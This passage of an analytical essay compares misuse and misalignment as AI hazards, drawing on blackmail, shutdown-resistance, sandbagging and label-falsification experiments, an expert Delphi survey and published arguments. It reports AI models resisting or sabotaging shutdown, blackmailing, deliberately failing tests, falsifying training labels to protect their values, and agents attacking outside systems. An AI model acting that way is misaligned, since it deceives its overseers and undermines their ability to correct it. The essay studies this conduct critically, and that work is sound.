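The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later tried to measure this in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, which describes more than 600,000 runs of 23 models in 11 settings, with 12 features of the settings switched on and off at random. Six features were strategic, such as a conflict of goals or a threat to the model's operation, and the other six included the date and the wording of instructions. Each group explained about half of the change in unsanctioned behaviour, though this split depends on which 12 features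 AISI chose. A conflict of goals multiplied the rate of such behaviour by roughly 1.5. That supports Anthropic's claim that such conflicts matter, but the effect is much smaller than the jump from zero to 96 per cent in the blackmail scene.

Another objection is that the model is playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to an actor who can convincingly play a gangster without wanting to break anyone's knees. The usual reply is that Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation was real, whereas a model playing a part would presumably do so more often when it thought the scene was staged. This reply is weaker than it looks because Anthropic did not assign the model its belief, so whatever led it to call a scene real in some runs may also have led it to blackmail. The beliefs a model states also may not drive its behaviour. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is better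 evidence because the researchers changed the model's internal state directly, and the effect was about seven percentage points.

Summerfield and colleagues also complain that researchers base large claims on anecdotes. In one much-repeated story, GPT-4 hires a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretends to be blind so that the worker will solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. The complaint applies less to the blackmail study, which has a hundred runs per condition and a control. It applies more to Anthropic's statement that models are "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions", because the runs show only what the models did and wrote, and intention has to be inferred from that.

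AISI's researchers do not rule out scheming. They expect some readers to object that scheming would be so dangerous that even weak evidence should count, and they reply that the stakes should not change how anyone reads the data. They are right about how to read the data, but a company can still take precautions against a danger it considers unproven. Mythos 5 has since invented false identities on GitHub during an ordinary hacking exercise, which weakens the claim that models deceive only in scenarios written to tempt them.

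### Did the models resist shutdown?

In another test, the research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a more mundane explanation, that the models had two conflicting instructions and it was unclear which took priority. A team at the company rebuilt the test with a strict standard, counting anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. Compliance rose to 84 per cent when the instructions warned it about the shutdown and told it to comply, and to 100 per cent when they made clear that the shutdown took precedence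 over everything else.

Gemini's compliance stayed at 100 per cent even when the team said they would also wipe the model and install a newer one, which should have triggered any survival instinct. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

Palisade ran its own follow-up and was not persuaded. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, one of its prompts told models to allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished, and to put this above "literally any other instruction". That wording seems to leave little ambiguity. Stricter prompts mostly reduced resistance, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 per cent. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own version of the test and found that they worked less well than the prompts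 it had written itself. It concluded that small changes in wording affect the results too much for this test to reveal a survival drive. Its experiments did not include Grok 4, so the increase in that model's resistance remains unexplained.

A reader of Google DeepMind's post argued that the team had explained away the real concern. The reader said that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is treating survival as an instrumental goal, as Omohundro predicted for a chess robot, and that developers cannot write a special instruction for every such goal. A team member replied that a model can reason this way about one task without having developed a general tendency to preserve itself. Under both accounts, the resistance is a hazard of narrow objectives, and neither account requires the model to value its own life or wish anyone harm.

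Some later results are harder to explain as attempts to finish a task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model after good past interactions with it. Google DeepMind had found in separate tests that scheming almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, but Song, who led the new experiments, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language. A survival drive is also a poor explanation, because saving another model doesn't protect the model that does it. The behavior may be closer to the loyalty among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

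### A wrong goal or a hot mess

All these arguments assume that a misbehaving model is pursuing a goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this, pointing out that humans are clever yet often a "hot mess" of shifting and self-defeating aims, and that very capable machines might be the same. He and others tested the idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) by checking whether models' mistakes are consistent.

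Suppose, to invent an example, that the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 13 every time, and another answers 13 half the time and 7 the other half. Both are always wrong by 3, so their average squared error is 9. The first model's error is all bias, a steady pull in one direction. The second model's answers average 10, so its error is all variance, or scatter. The paper splits error in this way and measures the share that comes from scatter:

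error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

A score of 0 means the model errs in the same way every time, as a system with a fixed wrong goal would. A score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors varied between attempts. The pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which suggests it isn't just a result of harder questions taking longer. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time.

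Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter result was very noisy. The paper concludes that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the measure does not indicate how dangerous a model is. A system that hardly ever erred could still score close to 1 if its few errors were scattered. If a model that should never blackmail does so with probability p, its average squared error is p. Bias contributes p² and variance contributes p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. Claude Opus 4, with a blackmail rate of 96 per cent, would score 0.04, and GPT-4o, with a rate of 15 per cent, would score 0.85. Any rare misdeed therefore counts as incoherent, however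 carefully the model plans it.

In the discussion under RobertM's post, the researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured and that parts of the paper's accompanying blog post were sloppy. They revised the wording but stood by the main finding. One of them argued that if a model's unwanted goals differ from one run to the next, its copies are less likely to work together towards a bad end. The argument is fair for a lasting takeover, but much less reassuring for a single agent with access to a power station.

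The paper gives some reason to rank hostile motives lower, at least those that would have to last, but no reason to rank narrow objectives lower. Hägele and colleagues exclude cases in which developers train a model towards the wrong goal, and they worry that this kind of error would become the dominant one as models improve. The attack on Hugging Face, which followed training that had rewarded cheating, looks like an example of this error.

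### Telling the motives apart

A model could send the same threatening email to protect itself, to complete its task or out of ill will. Researchers can distinguish these motives by changing what the harm would achieve and checking whether the model still causes it.

| Possible motive | Revealing change | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Shut the model down only after it has finished | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time |
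| Task completion | Keep the threat of replacement but remove the assigned goal | GPT-4.1's blackmail fell from 80% to 0%, Claude Opus 4's only from 96% to 86% |
| Ill will | Remove both the threat and the conflict of goals | None of the 16 models blackmailed anyone |

GPT-4.1 behaved as if only the task mattered. Opus 4's behaviour is harder to explain, because Anthropic had told it that its replacement shared its goals. In this version, some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, some distrusted the description of the new system, and others assumed that losing them must be bad for the company. Anthropic suspects a mixture of these reasons. The result for ill will is the clearest of the three, since a spiteful model could have exposed the affair for its own sake. Even so, a model that never blackmailed anyone in 100 runs could still have a true blackmail rate of up to about 3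 per cent.

Such comparisons work only if the model understands what its user wants. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson and Aditya re-examined a test in which models deliberately failed arithmetic questions after reading that a score above 50 per cent would prevent their deployment. The failures had looked like self-preservation, but the prompt also said that the testers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and DeepSeek R1 often took this as a request to score low. After Gerson and Aditya removed the confusion, R1's rate of deliberate failure fell from about 60 per cent to 4 per cent, and o3's from 32 per cent to zero.

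The most convincing test of motive so far reverses only the consequence of an act. Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which another AI had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI models. The models had to label whether that AI had followed its operator's instructions, and it plainly had not. When the prompt said that a "non-compliant" label would help train future models out of such refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false label 74 per cent of the time. When the prompt said instead that a "compliant" label would help train future models out of compliance, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Other companies' models falsified far fewer labels, but the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models would be especially likely to defend.

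None of the three motives fits this result well. Opus 4.8 was failing at its assigned task, and it was trying to prevent harm. In some of its reasoning, it described the label as training future versions of itself, so it may have been protecting its values, if not its existence. It still lied in 17 per cent of cases when given an explicit option to decline. Its operator would have received false data despite the model's good intentions, and a model with a mistaken idea of what is right could falsify labels in the same way.

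## How experts rank the three hazards

Staged tests can help separate motives, but they can't show how often agents will do serious harm, and there are no past cases of the worst outcomes to count. Researchers have therefore turned to expert opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks.

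The panel gave misuse and misalignment broadly similar chances of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and the figures are too imprecise to rank one firmly above the other. Prominent people in the field still disagree strongly about the order, mostly because they expect the technology to develop in different ways.

### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity lets them respond to an argument without knowing the status of the person who made it. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

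For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Someone who expected moderate damage but feared much worse could put 70 points on a middle level and 10 on the top one. The top level meant more than a million deaths, at least 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable harm that is harder to count, such as a global collapse of democracy.

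The experts answered under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies would take no further measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers did not specify these efforts, so each expert may have pictured a different set.

The table gives the panel's average chance of catastrophe for six of the risks.

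| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | – | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The paper reports that the figure for misalignment fell by 8 percentage points to 9 per cent, so it started at about 17 per cent. The main table gives intervals only for the five risks with the highest average severity, which do not include misalignment.

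Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) quotes Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, as saying the nuclear and aviation industries would not tolerate risks that high. By that standard, misuse and misalignment both need urgent attention, whichever ranks higher.

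### Do the intervals support an order?

Dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks are half a percentage point apart, and their intervals almost coincide. Two averages can have overlapping intervals and still differ reliably, so it is better to look at the interval around the difference. If separate groups of experts had rated the two risks, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly

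√(4.75² + 6.2²) ≈ 7.8 percentage points

where 4.75 and 6.2 are half the widths of the two intervals. A larger panel of similar experts might therefore put dangerous capabilities 8 points ahead or 7 points behind.

The same calculation for dangerous capabilities and false information gives a difference of 8.7 points, with a margin of 6.6. So the panel probably did consider dangerous capabilities more likely to be catastrophic, even though those two intervals also overlap.

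Misalignment is about 4.5 points below dangerous capabilities and 4 points below weapons and cyberattacks. Neither gap is clear unless the uncertainty interval for misalignment is much narrower than the others. Many experts rated several of these risks, so comparing each expert's ratings across risks could be more precise. The published averages do not establish an order among the three.

Even a narrow interval would show only how much the average might change with a different panel of similar people, not how wrong they all might be. An average can also hide disagreement. A result of 17 per cent could mean that everyone said 17, or that two fifths of the panel said 40 and the rest said about 2. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how much weight to put on catastrophe, and that misalignment was among the risks they disagreed about more.

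The order differs on the study's other measures. By average severity, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tie at 3.49 out of 5. False information averages 3.44 because experts expected it to do a lot of moderate harm, although they gave it a much lower chance of catastrophe. Misalignment is outside the top five by average severity, but the experts thought it more likely than false information to end in catastrophe.

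The researchers also showed all 24 risks to every expert and asked which three worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 per cent and disinformation and influence at 22.1. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each had 21.6. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so even the top risk got only about twice the share expected by chance. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports 18 per cent for misalignment, but that figure should be treated with some caution because the same article wrongly names fraud and scams as the experts' top choice.

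The mitigation figures don't differ much between hazards either. The figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell by 9 points and the figure for misalignment fell by 8, from a lower starting point. Those two figures and the one for dangerous capabilities each fell by a little under half. The panel's answers therefore give little reason to think that ordinary precautions would work much better against one of these risks than another.

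### Fitting the categories to the hazards

The study divides misuse among three categories: weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation and influence, and fraud and scams. Between 26.8 and 48.9 per cent of experts chose at least one of the first two, depending on how many chose both, so concern about misuse may be much wider than the figure for any single category suggests.

Narrow objectives fit best under misalignment, which the study defines as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". This definition includes reward hacking, though the name suggests a machine with a will of its own. Some experts seem to have taken the name literally. One wrote that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals, and another that any harm would come from "human values imprinted into the model". Either could have given misalignment a low score while still expecting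 agents to break into other companies to pass a test.

The attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents could also count as a multi-agent risk. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the study, defines these risks as a separate category that includes collusion and cascading failures.

The study has no separate category for machines with hostile motives. They would fall under misalignment, together with agents that cheat on tests, and the results do not separate the two. The 17 per cent figure is therefore not the chance that machines will turn on people, and the results do not show where that hazard ranks.

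"Dangerous capabilities" is the hardest category to place because it describes what makes harm possible and leaves open who, if anyone, intended it. It covers abilities such as deception, hacking, weapons design and self-copying, whether a malicious person exploits them, a misaligned system uses them or something fails. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI that helped to make a biological weapon could belong both here and under weapons and cyberattacks. The panel gave these two risks almost the same score, and some experts may have had the same catastrophe in mind when rating both.

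That overlap also makes it wrong to combine the figures. MIT Sloan warns against adding the categories together for this reason, and because the scenarios may affect one another. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each would give about an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but the panel made no such forecast.

Several of the highest-rated risks are outside the three hazards. Competitive dynamics, a race in which developers release unsafe systems to get ahead, is better understood as a cause of the other risks. Power centralisation can happen without anyone breaking a law or any agent disobeying an instruction. Assuming mitigation is in place, the panel gave environmental harm from AI a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 9 per cent for misalignment, though only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm.

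### What the percentages are worth

The money threshold may raise misuse in the ranking. If cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year, as estimated earlier, it costs 2.5 trillion over five years. AI would need to raise that by only 4 per cent to add 100 billion dollars of damage, even without a single major attack. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at 10 billion dollars, but raised it because some risks were already causing more damage than that each year. Experts could reasonably have counted the total cost of many ordinary crimes as a catastrophe. They more probably had a single disaster in mind for misalignment, which had caused few losses by 2025.

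Experts rated the chance of catastrophe only for risks in their own fields. They know those fields better than outsiders do, but people who devote their careers to a danger may overestimate it. If specialists in every field overestimated equally, the ranking would stay the same, but nobody has measured whether they do. The experts who took part may also have been more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part, and others volunteered through a public form.

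The answers are the beliefs of panellists who had no record of accurate forecasts. Researchers who study long-range forecasting have found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best generalist forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, so the Delphi panel's highest figure is about 60 to 2,000 times as large.

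Much of that gap may come from different definitions. The tournaments counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, while the Delphi threshold for deaths is 800 times lower and financial losses alone can meet it. The comparison therefore can't show that either group is wrong. Saeri and colleagues add that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. But a tenfold difference could lower an estimate of 21.5 per cent to about 2 per cent, which is a far larger change than the gap between any two risks in the table.

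The panel also finished eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. Experts who had doubted that AI systems could pursue unwanted goals might now raise their estimate for misalignment. They would also have reasons to raise their estimate for misuse, since most of the thefts and espionage that Anthropic described in September 2026 happened after the last round. The Quinnipiac poll from that month still found more concern about misuse, but it surveyed the public rather than experts.

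### Putting misuse first

The case for ranking misuse first requires no theory of machine motives, because some people with harmful aims already use AI and adapt when a safeguard stops them. One Delphi panellist called cyberattacks by states and others "a permanent fixture" of AI risk. A model that behaves perfectly in every test can still do damage if its user lies about the purpose of a task.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio's team published in February 2026, supports this order in terms of the strength of the evidence. It treats AI use by criminals and state-linked hackers as an established fact. It judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

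The evidence for misuse is better partly because misuse started earlier. Criminals could use a chatbot to write a phishing email long before any model could run an attack for days without help. A ranking based on confirmed victims therefore tends to put a newer hazard lower, even if it is growing faster. The judgement on loss of control also predates the July attack on Hugging Face.

The argument for ranking misuse first is more convincing when AI greatly increases what an attacker can do, as it may have for the lone activist who stole records from European political groups.

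### Putting loss of control first

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists loss of control, misuse and economic disruption among the serious risks of AI, without explicitly ranking them. But in September 2026 he called for slower progress, and the two developments that he says convinced him both concern control.

Amodei believes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. He also believes it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He accepts that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but argues that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe.

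For example, he fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would pass the Delphi study's threshold even if nobody died, and the agents would not have to wish anyone harm.

The argument depends on the agents becoming more capable while their behaviour stays the same, and the main dispute is whether that is realistic. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that clear instructions and the software used in its public products can make attacks on outsiders much rarer, so behaviour may improve as abilities grow. But training that rewards success can also make behaviour worse, as it seems to have done at OpenAI. Defenders will have better AI too. Amodei's warning covers a period from about March to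 September 2027, which makes it easier to check than most. A year without such an attack would not refute it, though, because he says only that agents could be capable of one.

Amodei also thinks extra time would now be useful, which is a separate reason to prioritize control. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the relevant problems. Today's models do deceive, cheat and hack, so he believes another year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel which measures would work, so their survey is not evidence for or against this view.

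Amodei has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, and he acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation to suit itself. But his proposals would also constrain Anthropic, which has agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), casts doubt on any fixed ranking. He discusses misuse and loss of control together and rejects the idea that AI carries a set probability of disaster. The risk of criminal misuse depends on a model's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. The risk of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects the model, and on whether the developer will hold it back if something looks wrong. If he is right, a company that improved its classifiers but neglected its training could reverse the order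 of its hazards within a year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put loss of control much further ahead. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems rather than design them in detail, so developers cannot choose the goals a system ends up with. In their view, a system much more intelligent than people would probably have strange goals that leave no room for humans, and it would win any conflict. Here too, the system would kill people without hating them. They consider misuse secondary because a would-be dictator could control such a system no better than a well-meaning scientist could.

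Yudkowsky and Soares' prediction of human extinction depends on several steps for which today's incidents give only partial evidence. OpenAI's agents did pursue something their developer had not intended, but they showed no lasting aim beyond their tests. Models trained on human writing may also end up with goals closer to human ones than Yudkowsky and Soares assume. Someone can accept that training gives imperfect control over a model's goals and still doubt that the result would be human extinction. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in a tournament on existential risk put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. That is low compared with Yudkowsky and Soares' prediction, but it would still be an extraordinary risk in any other industry.

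### Doubts about catastrophe

Specialists interviewed after the summer's incidents were still divided. In ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology warned that vague instructions might next lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals. Peter Slattery, a researcher on the Delphi study, said he found the idea of AI escaping human control credible, but that it was very uncertain whether recursive self-improvement would work as feared.

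Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies AI and cybersecurity, was more sceptical. He told ABC News that the media hype about existential risk was "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". Other sceptics in the article objected that the warnings are usually vague hypotheticals. That is a fair complaint about many predictions of doom, but it applies less to Amodei's botnet or Jackson's hospitals, because both involve a known kind of attack and a kind of behaviour that investigators have already documented. Das was also commenting on how much attention extinction gets, and someone could agree with him and still expect agents to do serious damage on a smaller scale.

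Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a fuller version of the sceptical case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes could kill people, and that this gives society time to find and correct problems. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they consider.

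Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the user plans to send it to customers or to victims of fraud. They would therefore rely mostly on other defences, such as email filters and better-protected computers. Much of this defence would also work against a misaligned agent, since a well-secured server keeps out an intruder whether or not a person sent it. People who disagree about which hazard is worse could still support the same spending.

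Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where it relies on slow adoption. No customer had adopted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and a hospital that declines to use AI agents can still be attacked by agents running in someone else's test. But Hugging Face contained the attack within days, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to handle AI accidents. Their disagreement with Amodei is largely about whether the next attack will be small enough to handle the same way.

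### When an obedient machine is the danger

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that there may be a trade-off between preventing misuse and preventing misalignment, which most people discuss as separate problems with separate remedies. They consider a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work and powerful enough to dominate humanity.

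Such a system may take control from people if it is misaligned, because power would help it achieve almost any goal. If it is aligned with its operators, it will do what they want, and they may want to take over a country. Misuse on this scale requires at least some success in alignment, because the operators need a system that will carry out their plan.

A simple formula shows what this means for a ranking. Let a be the probability that the system follows its operators' aims, T the chance of a catastrophe if it does not, and M the chance that the operators cause one if it does:

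total risk = (1 − a) × T + a × M

Suppose, for illustration, that T is 20 per cent and M is 10 per cent. When a is one half, misalignment contributes 10 percentage points and misuse 5, a total of 15. If better alignment raises a to nine tenths, misalignment contributes 2 points and misuse 9, a total of 11. The total risk has fallen, but the risk from misuse has risen and is now the larger of the two.

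Better alignment reduces the total only if T is larger than M. Someone who thinks a few people with such a machine would almost certainly abuse it could reach the opposite conclusion from the same formula. M also depends on who the operators are and what limits their power, which is one reason Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider governance especially important.

The trade-off exists only if misaligned systems are dangerous, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss two objections to the claim that they are. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that a moderate amount of power is enough for most goals, and that seizing more has drawbacks as well as benefits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far superior to people, and that a system with a limitless goal, such as maximising pleasure, could always use more resources. A system might also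 seek power while pursuing its goal more directly, much as people look after their general health even though drinking water matters more for staying alive.

The other objection is that an AGI might not pursue a single goal, because training could instead give it a collection of habits that compete in different situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a useful AGI would still need to plan, and that a system able to plan would notice that power is useful. They add that even if the AGI didn't plan, training would favour habits that help get things done, and some of those could involve gaining power. They present these replies as plausible, and accept that establishing the argument would take extensive empirical evidence.

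The dilemma can be avoided, because an "aligned" system could follow the wishes of its user or those of its developer. A model that obeys its user will help a thief, but one that follows its developer's rules may refuse. This protects the public from criminal users, but not from a malicious developer or a malicious government that controls one.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that today's models may involve a milder form of the same trade-off, and some evidence fits this. In the 2025 espionage campaign, a model less prone than Claude to inventing results would have been more useful to the attackers. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 never helped the dishonest founder in the staged test, so a capable model does not have to help every user who asks.

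Refusing bad users also requires a model to judge its users' aims, and a model that makes such judgements can act against the people responsible for it. Claude Opus 4.8 did this when it falsified labels to keep future models from becoming more compliant. Training a model simply to obey, in order to prevent such deception, would also remove one obstacle to misuse.
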